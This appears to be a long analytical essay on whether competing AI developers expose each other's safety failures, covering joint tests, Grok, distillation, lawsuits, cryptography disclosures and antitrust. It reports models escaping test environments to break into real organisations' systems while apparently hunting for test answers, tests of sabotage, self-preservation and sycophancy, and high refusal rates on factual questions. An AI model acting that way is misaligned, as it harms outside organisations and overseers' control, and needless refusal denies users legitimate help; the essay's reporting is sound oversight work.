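The testers used the interfaces that software developers use, with some safety filters relaxed so that they would not interfere (ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests*). They wanted to find the worst actions the models might attempt if they had the chance, rather than recreate ordinary use. OpenAI also stressed that the tests were not full threat models, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. A threat model would estimate who could do what damage with a system and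 whether the safeguards would stop them. The results therefore show what kinds of bad behaviour the models were prone to, but not how often customers encountered it.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in simulated scenarios involving misuse, sabotage, self-preservation and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong or in danger. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), Anthropic found no serious misalignment, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse. They gave detailed instructions for making drugs, and Anthropic also reported that models helped with bombs and with planning attacks on sporting events. The company judged o3 better aligned than its own models.

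OpenAI's tests of Claude gave mixed results too. The Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were better at resisting jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered far more often but were also wrong more often. A company could present either pattern as safer. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said afterwards that the right balance was probably in between.

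Anthropic's praise for o3 is some evidence that the exercise was honest, since a company that only wanted to embarrass a competitor would not have praised its model. But fewer people used o3 than GPT-4o, which was the standard model in ChatGPT at the time of the tests and was among the models Anthropic criticised.

Sycophancy is a real danger, and Anthropic saw it to some degree in every model, including its own, except o3. The day before the two companies published their findings, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, had encouraged him. The lawsuit did more than Anthropic's tests to make the public aware of the problem, as lawsuits did with tobacco.

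The tests seem to have changed little. OpenAI pointed to improvements in GPT-5, which it had released three weeks before publication, and Anthropic had replaced Claude Opus 4 with a newer version the same week GPT-5 came out. Each company had therefore let its competitor criticise models it had already superseded, which limited the commercial damage. But OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to paying ChatGPT users until February 2026.

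Either company could also end the arrangement at any time. In early August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. It promised to keep allowing access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, and Zaremba said the dispute was unrelated to the joint tests. Researchers at both companies said they hoped to continue the tests, but as of December 2026 the companies are not known to have repeated them or to have included Google, Meta or xAI.

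### What rivals' staff said about Grok

Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were much blunter about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had not agreed to any tests. On 8 July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, some praising Hitler. The next day xAI released a new model, Grok 4, without a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's safety tests.

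Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, wrote that he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor, but that xAI's handling of safety was "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called xAI's release reckless. Both were complaining about danger on their personal accounts, and neither stood to win many customers by it.

Their complaint was easy to check, because anyone could see that xAI had published nothing. It was harder to know whether xAI had tested the model. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, and was advising xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results.

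The critics' employers could be accused of a milder version of the same conduct. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, arguing that it was not a frontier model, and Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. Marks conceded that the other companies' practices had problems. This probably made him more believable, and it did Anthropic little harm because its documentation was comparatively thorough.

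xAI published a model card for Grok 4 on 20 August, six weeks after the release. The criticism may have hurried it along. xAI had also just signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which requires signatories to document how they handle severe risks, so it would probably have had to write something similar anyway.

Rivals said much less about a more harmful episode. Around the end of 2025, users discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real women and children to undress them or put them in sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and British, Californian and EU authorities opened investigations. In mid-January 2026, xAI restricted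 the feature.

Victims, journalists, campaigners and governments brought about that change. No major AI developer is known to have complained to a regulator. Google, which runs the app store for Android phones, could have acted on its own, but it took no public action even after three US senators asked it and Apple to remove X and Grok from their stores.

One likely reason is that Grok's competitors had a smaller version of the same problem. In December 2025 *Wired* had reported that people were using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photographs of clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis. Those companies had stricter rules than xAI and blocked far more requests, but a campaign against Grok would have encouraged reporters to test Gemini and ChatGPT. Cigarette makers had the same reason to avoid the subject of compensation.

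The heads of xAI and OpenAI did accuse each other of endangering people a few days later. On 20 January Musk shared a post that linked ChatGPT to several deaths and told people not to let their loved ones use it. Within hours Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that more than 50 people had reportedly died in crashes involving Autopilot, the driver assistance system in Musk's Tesla cars, and added a remark about Grok. Neither man offered new evidence. Altman's reply is a clear case of the retaliation that makes companies hesitate to accuse a competitor, although it doesn't seem to have discouraged Musk.

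### Complaints that others copied their models

American developers have complained to governments mostly about Chinese developers. The complaints concern distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers. Distillation is a normal way to make a smaller version of one's own model, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

In February 2026 OpenAI told the US House committee on China that the Chinese company DeepSeek was trying to get round its restrictions and copy its models. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax was responsible for about 13 million of these and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

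Anthropic said that distilled copies were dangerous because they might lack the safeguards that stop Claude from helping people make biological weapons or attack computer systems. This is reasonable, because a company can copy a model's skills without copying its refusals. But a cheap copy also takes customers, and a Chinese company's copy would have hurt Anthropic's sales just as much with the safeguards intact. The complaints resemble the drug makers' suits over compounded weight-loss drugs, where patients' safety and revenue both gave the manufacturers reason to sue.

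The exchanges passed through Anthropic's own servers, so it could count the accounts and see their requests without inside access to any other company. But outsiders had only Anthropic's word for the figures and for its conclusion about who was behind the accounts.

These complaints got a quick response. In April 2026 the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese organisations of distilling American models on an industrial scale and promised to help companies defend themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also began to share information about distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded with Microsoft in 2023. The three competitors thus had a channel for reporting misconduct to each other, which they used against companies outside the group.

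### Musk's case against OpenAI

The largest lawsuit between AI developers began with an accusation about safety. Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. In 2024, a year after starting xAI, he sued OpenAI and Altman. He argued that they had promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity but had turned OpenAI into a business closely tied to Microsoft.

The claims that reached trial concerned money and control, chiefly whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and enriched itself unfairly. Musk's lawyers put the wrongful gains at up to $134 billion. OpenAI replied that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company as long as he ran it. It countersued in April 2025, accusing him of harassing a competitor.

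In May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, found that Musk had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted its finding, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises. OpenAI had already completed its restructuring in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained conditions on safety and on the non-profit's control. Musk's suit may have added to the pressure for those conditions, but the attorneys general had their own legal powers over charities and negotiated separately from the suit.

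The documents from the case revealed more about OpenAI than the verdict did. In a deposition that became public in 2025, Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, confirmed that he had sent OpenAI's independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, shortly before they briefly dismissed Altman in 2023. That testimony could help people judge whether they can rely on OpenAI's safety promises, and it became public because a wealthy competitor with a personal grievance was willing to pay for years of litigation.

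xAI's other suits had less to do with danger. In 2025 it accused OpenAI of hiring its staff to obtain trade secrets, and sued Apple and OpenAI over the place of ChatGPT on the iPhone.

### Who revealed the break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026 several companies found that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were taking a hacking test and were apparently looking for the answers, according to the software developer Willison (2026), in *30th July 2026*.

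Willison writes that this prompted Anthropic to check its own logs. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could conceivably have reached the internet. In three incidents, spread over six runs, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest was in April and had gone unnoticed, or at least unreported, for about three months. McKerchar, of the security firm Sophos, stresses that Anthropic found the activity by reading its own transcripts.

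| Made public in 2026 | Whose model | What it entered or did | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI announced it |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Systems of three organisations | Anthropic, after searching its records |
| 4 August | Anthropic | Unauthorised actions on the live internet | UK AI Security Institute, which was testing the model |
| August | Meta | Another company's systems | Meta confirmed it |
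| 9 September | Anthropic | A fourth outside system | Anthropic, after a wider search |
| September | Google | Systems of three companies | Google confirmed it |

CNN reported Meta's case and The Indian Express reported Google's. No competitor is known to have exposed any of the six cases. Hugging Face, which was a victim, is the only other AI company known to have been able to notice an intrusion from its own records.

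The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was the only outside tester to reveal an incident. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, whereas a mistake in another company's test environment had connected the systems in the July incidents. The institute could see what the model did because it was running the test, and a rival would have needed the same access.

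In this case, AI companies influenced each other by admitting their own incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) encouraged other AI developers to review their records as Anthropic had done. An admission does less harm to the second company's reputation than to the first's, because the first has already received the worst publicity, and a company that keeps quiet while others confess risks looking worse later. Car makers hurried to confess for a similar reason once one member had reported their cartel, although they were also competing for smaller fines.

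A company can miss cases in its own records even when it searches sincerely. Anthropic's first search, which it delegated to AI agents, missed one of the four known cases. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company then widened the search from 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found no more. A company that preferred not to know could have stopped after the first search, or never searched at all, and its competitors could not have detected this.

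According to its September assessment, Anthropic also signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the incidents over an initial eight weeks. METR would see transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and employees could tell it confidential information. This is more access than OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other in 2025, when each tested only what any developer could buy, with some filters relaxed. Neither company seems likely to let a competitor interview its staff.

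As part of its self-reporting, OpenAI also concluded in late August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the Hugging Face hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### Statements that name a company, and statements that don't

The day after OpenAI's admission, OpenAI and Anthropic joined Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and more than 100 other companies in an open letter about cyberattacks. They warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks by people using AI, and called for "collective action", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of the signatories make the models that attackers might use. The warning may well have been right, but the signatories described the danger as one everybody faced and did not compare how well each developer guarded against it.

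Employees have also signed statements about the industry as a whole. In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) made on the day of publication has 1,134 signatures.

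| Employer | Signatures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| All others | 18 | 2% |

About a quarter of the signatories (267) stayed anonymous, even though the statement accused nobody and some of their own bosses had signed it. People who withheld their names from such a mild request are unlikely to accuse a particular company publicly. Even collective support for slowing down carried a legal risk. In September, chatbot subscribers sued four developers, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement.

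On 18 November 2026, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public for the first time, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports three charges that the organisers made against Anthropic. They said it had presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. They also said that in February it had removed its unilateral pause commitments from its safety framework, which sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and that it had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. All three charges concern danger, and outsiders could check them against published documents.

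Anthropic's competitors had a commercial reason to sign, since a poor share sale would have left Anthropic with less money to compete. Yet none of the 92 people named on the site at its launch was listed as a current employee of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI. The signatories closest to being one were Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face; Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who now runs River AI; and Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI researcher. Rob Pike, a programmer who used to work at Google, also signed. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the total had passed 1,000 by 24 November, so less prominent employees of competitors may have signed later.

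Hendrycks, the director of the Center that organised the statement, had become safety adviser to xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, in 2023. That does not show that xAI had anything to do with the statement. The statement's introduction accuses Anthropic's rivals, which would include xAI, of joining the same race, and many of the signatories had criticised the whole industry for years.

That introduction probably helps explain why competitors' staff did not sign. An OpenAI researcher who signed would have been accusing OpenAI of racing to build the same thing. The signatories singled out Anthropic because it advertises its concern for safety, so they were accusing it of hypocrisy as much as of dangerous conduct. Its competitors could have accused it of hypocrisy only by arguing that they had promised less.

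The statement had no visible effect on investors. The next day, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest IPO on record, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion.

Anthropic had defended its change of policy in February partly by pointing to its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". OpenAI had similarly reserved the right, in April 2025, to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Both companies therefore say that a competitor's lower standards could lead them to lower their own. Shleifer's model predicts this response to a competitor's misconduct, although neither company has said that it would abandon safeguards altogether. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and still keep its safeguards at a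 more protective level.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The companies' most important joint act concerned a danger that neither had created. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, in identical texts (Anthropic 2026), that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses have always existed because they lie in the underlying mathematics. No software maker can repair them, so people have to move to different methods of encryption.

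On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). On 2 December US agencies revealed that AI companies had privately reported other discoveries, which affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects the government's own codes, urged operators of classified networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods.

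By then the companies had been talking to the government for months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and a government AI testing centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it.

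In their joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They did not name any affected systems. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries, and they had restricted access to the findings. They planned to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than intended.

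This can be read as responsible restraint. A published method would help attackers at once, while banks, hospitals and governments need years to change their encryption. Project Zero can set a deadline because a single company can usually fix the affected product, but here there is nobody to give a deadline to. VandeHei called the outcome smart and proactive. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, an article mostly about Anthropic's earlier findings, Knodel (2026) argued that responsible communication sometimes means waiting.

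The companies also reported a hazard to officials and told the public about it, even though the news could have led to restrictions on their research. Tobacco companies had avoided doing this for decades. Unlike cigarette makers, these companies had no product that the finding itself threatened.

On the other reading, two competitors and a secretive agency decided together what everyone else may know. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) makes the fullest case for this. Soghoian, who published the emails in the Facebook smear case, points out that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is responsible for civilian encryption standards, named no affected algorithm either. As he understands it, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to information if they speak. He wants independent cryptographers to be briefed and free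 to talk, and NIST rather than the NSA to speak for the government.

Secrecy also caused problems. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that the lack of information led to increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks were days from being vulnerable. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged. Soghoian worries that a panicked, rushed migration could take important systems down.

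The secret may also not have been well kept from skilled attackers. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the methods the NSA had told operators to remove that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common form of encryption. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve, P-256, was broken, though he noted that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than other people do. If these inferences are right, experts, including hostile ones, already know roughly where to look, and the public has learned the least.

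In their joint statement, the companies wrote that American developers are not the only ones doing such research, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser against slowing it down. Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that testing cryptography strengthens it. But if two companies found weaknesses independently, a third may find them soon, or may already have. That makes it more urgent to tell people which systems are affected, as well as to continue the research.

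Restraint is a better explanation for withholding the method than for withholding the dates. An attacker gains little from knowing whether OpenAI found a weakness in June or in October, although a date might reveal which model was capable of finding it. The public needs the dates to judge whether the companies reported "promptly" and how long people relied on encryption that insiders knew was weaker than it seemed. Publishing together also gives neither company a reason to correct the other's account. If they had competed for credit, as mathematicians do, one of them would probably have disclosed more.

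Still, the government's involvement makes this a poor example of an agreement between competitors. Officials asked for the pause and advised on disclosure, and the companies argued publicly against restricting such research. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them had paused. According to a Reuters report that Soghoian cites, the NSA had already shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and had proposed rules for any that continued. Researchers would need security clearances, and the NSA would see their findings, including new weaknesses, before the public did. The companies would then have less say over what to publish.

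## Whether AI companies are placed to check one another

OpenAI and Anthropic used unreleased models to find the cryptographic weaknesses, so neither could have learned of the other's discovery by testing the other's products. AI companies can check much of what their competitors sell, but many of the dangers that worry safety researchers arise earlier, while a company is still training a model or using it internally.

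### What a competitor can see

There is a strong case that AI companies can check one another's released models. Anyone can buy access to a chatbot, send it thousands of prompts and count how often it helps with a forbidden task. A competing developer knows which prompts to try because it attacks its own models the same way. Some developers, including most of the leading Chinese ones, also publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A competitor can download these and run the model on its own machines, where the developer cannot cut off access.

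The results are also fairly easy to check, because when an AI company publishes its prompts, anyone can repeat the test the same day. The figures will rarely match exactly, since a model's answers vary between attempts and the developer may have updated it in the meantime, but these causes would not easily explain a large difference.

Competitors cannot test a model before its release. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in the company's safety framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it did. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Competitors knew this only because OpenAI announced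 it. They also cannot see whether a company protects its model weights from theft.

METR, the non-profit that also agreed to investigate Anthropic's break-ins, has probably seen more of the inside of an AI company than any of that company's competitors has. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks and let it interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. A company improving its models this quickly might reach dangerous capabilities before it has built safeguards for them.

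According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on the missing material.

The redactions show why a competitor could not have done this job. Evidence that a company is progressing dangerously fast includes the methods that make it fast, which competitors would like to have. Anthropic has a good reason for secrecy, since publishing the details could speed up everyone else. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed to the redactions.

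A second report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), compared the company's public account with a private version. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the public version would have had little basis for that objection.

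### What employees carry with them

Staff who change jobs take some of this knowledge to competitors. California, where most leading US developers have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that forbid people to join a competitor. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). He joined Anthropic later that month.

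Leike was speaking for himself, and Anthropic did not turn his criticism into a complaint of its own. A company that used a recruit's confidential knowledge against their previous employer would risk a trade secrets suit like the one xAI brought against OpenAI. Until that month, departing OpenAI employees also risked losing shares they had already earned if they did not promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the demand after press reports. Since January 2026, a California law has protected some employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, mainly those whose job is to assess such risks.

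Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date quickly. If Anthropic is progressing as fast as METR estimates, someone who left a year ago knows little about its current models, though they may know a lot about how its managers treat warnings.

Hiring from rivals may even discourage accusations. Each leading company employs people who know its competitors' weak points, so it can answer an accusation with one of its own.

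### What a company would gain by speaking

AI companies have a reason to expose each other's dangerous conduct that cigarette makers never had. Several of their leaders have warned that advanced AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. If they are right, an accident at one company could kill the staff and owners of the others, whereas a car maker suffers very little from a competitor's exhaust.

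This reason is weaker than it sounds, because everyone would benefit from preventing the accident but only the accuser would bear the burden of the quarrel. Each company can hope that another will speak, or that METR or a government will find the problem. A company whose own next model carries the same danger would also invite the same accusation against itself.

A reputation for safety can also win customers, because businesses that give a model their code and client records have good reason to care who made it. In February 2026, shortly after OpenAI announced advertisements in ChatGPT, Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials mocking chatbots that carry advertising. Altman called the commercials dishonest. Anthropic could make this attack because Claude carried no advertisements, much as Tylenol's maker could attack Advil over stomach bleeding.

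Few companies can show that they are so clearly safer than their rivals on serious dangers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all had models that broke into outside systems in 2026. Customers also have little reason to switch over some dangers, because a person choosing a coding assistant bears almost none of the risk that a stranger will use the same model to design a weapon.

The leading companies have also invested in one another. Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, according to court filings, and rents it computing power. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the restructuring of October 2025, and a few weeks later it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. A scandal at Anthropic would therefore hurt Google as both a shareholder and a supplier, and Google would have to win many of Anthropic's customers to make up the loss.

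The speed of the industry, however, encourages companies to speak up. In the worked example of retaliation, a company speaks up if it doesn't expect to face the same competitor for long. An AI company that expects one developer to pull far ahead within a few years has less to fear from a long feud, and one that is losing has the least to fear. This may partly explain why Musk, whose company started late, has accused OpenAI so freely.

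### Clauses about competitors' models

Some safety frameworks let a company loosen its safeguards because of what a competitor does. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that a competitor's release had really changed the risks, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it publicly.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's 1 September announcement about Astra still linked to the 2025 version.

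Other developers have adopted similar terms. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that whether it adopted some measures might depend on whether others did. Anthropic's October 2024 framework allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, and Anthropic promised to press the US government to regulate if it did so. Time reported that the February 2026 version instead committed Anthropic to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts.

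The argument for these clauses is that safeguards achieve little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, so a company that kept expensive protections would lose customers without making anyone safer. Without an escape clause, companies might also write weaker frameworks from the start.

The argument that one more unguarded model adds little risk becomes dangerous when several companies use it in turn. Suppose the first such model creates a 2% yearly chance of a catastrophe, and each later one adds only 0.4 percentage points because most people who would misuse it already have the first. Each later company can truthfully say that its own model adds little, but after five of them the yearly risk has doubled to 4%.

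These clauses reward companies for watching each other, since OpenAI cannot use its exception without examining the competitor's model and safeguards. A public announcement would also draw attention to the competitor that caused the change. But a company that wants to release quickly gains more from a careless competitor than from a reformed one, because it loses its reason for the exception if it persuades the competitor to add safeguards. OpenAI could correct this by promising to report the competitor to a regulator before loosening its own requirements, as the 2024 version of Anthropic's policy came close to doing.

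### Who has to act on a complaint

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives competitors their clearest way to complain. Under Article 85, any person or company with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to the national authority that supervises AI products. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Article does not require it to investigate or give the complainant a decision.

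The European Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 89 of the AI Act lets "downstream providers", companies that build an AI model into a system, complain to the Commission about these developers. A complaint must give reasons, describe the facts and name the provisions at issue. The Act's definition of a downstream provider includes companies that build in their own models, so read literally, it would let OpenAI complain about Anthropic. But the Article seems to have been written for customers who depend on somebody else's model, so the Commission might read it more narrowly. Microsoft would qualify on either reading, because it sells products that run on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as well as its own.

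Competitors might also go to court. In *Lindenapotheke*, decided by the EU's Court of Justice in 2024, a pharmacist sued a German competitor who sold medicines on Amazon, arguing that the seller needed customers' explicit consent to process their orders because an order for medicine reveals something about a person's health. German law treats breaches of certain rules as unfair competition and lets competitors sue over them. The seller answered that EU data protection law leaves enforcement to the authorities and to the people whose data is involved.

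The Court held that EU data protection law does not prevent countries from letting competitors sue. It expected such suits to protect customers better, even though the competitor was pursuing its own interest. Germany's highest civil court applied the ruling in March 2025 and decided for the competing pharmacist.

A German AI company could try the same argument with the AI Act, whose complaint article applies "without prejudice to other administrative or judicial remedies". But the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so a German judge might decline to rule on them. No court appears to have settled this. If the argument worked, suing would have a big advantage over filing a complaint, because the judge would have to decide the case.

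The United States has no comparable federal law. California requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services. Members of the public, presumably including competitors, can also report incidents, but the office is required to review only the developers' own reports. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

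That leaves the Lanham Act for competitors who want an American judge to examine a safety claim. It suits specific promises, such as that a model refuses 99% of requests for help with explosives. Courts usually treat a vague boast like "the safest AI" as puffery, which nobody can sue over. Customers have already sued Anthropic over a concrete claim, though the claim concerned usage limits rather than safety. According to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*, a federal magistrate judge found the company's advertising of its top subscriptions "plausibly misleading" and let a narrower case continue.

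Many safety claims appear in technical reports, where the Act is harder to use. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a maker of a lung treatment for premature babies sued over a journal article that reported fewer deaths with a competitor's product. A federal appeals court dismissed the claim, holding that conclusions drawn from honest data on an unsettled scientific question are not grounds for a false advertising suit. Much of AI safety testing is unsettled in this sense, so competitors probably could not win a suit over a developer's over-optimistic conclusion unless the developer had invented or misreported its results.

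### The antitrust difficulty

Antitrust law does not stop a company from testing a competitor's model and publishing the results. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, so it does not apply to a company acting alone. US courts also protect companies that petition the government, even if they do it to hurt a competitor, unless the petition is a sham. Antitrust risk arises when companies agree to check each other and act on what they find.

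On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could catch up. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), Altman, Musk and Hassabis all replied the same day that they agreed. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one.

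Four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued six days after the essay appeared, on behalf of all paying customers. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows that the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent. They rely on public statements by executives and on press reports rather than leaked documents. In one report, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

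Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down on its own. They argue that a competitive market allows for responsibility, so they too expect competition to discipline dangerous companies. But their complaint also quotes the employees' statement of July 2026, which described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

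Lawyers are cautious because of the potential damages. Suppose a court found that a slowdown had made a subscription worth $2 less a month to 10 million people for a year. Their loss would be $240 million, which the Sherman Act would triple to $720 million.

Felstead argues that this fear deters useful cooperation, and suggests it may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's released models in 2025. The International Center for Law & Economics cited this suggestion when it argued that legal uncertainty stops collaborations before they begin. Neither offers evidence from the two companies. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report for reasons unrelated to antitrust, which suggests that commercial secrecy would have been reason enough to keep a competitor away from unreleased models.

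Courts condemn price fixing automatically, but they judge most other cooperation between companies under the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits to competition against its harms. Joint testing would probably fall under the rule of reason. A joint pause is legally riskier because it resembles an agreement to restrict output. One US statute treats joint research more leniently, partly by limiting damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes extending the statute to pauses that respond to a specific danger, under a transparent and time-limited procedure. A 2015 statute already exempts companies that share information about cyber threats from antitrust law, and Congress could pass a similar one for AI.

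Most of the antitrust experts questioned in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption from antitrust law but wanted the agencies to give guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited a 1978 Supreme Court case against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous. A third expert thought the developers had shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public, and wanted regulation before models are released.

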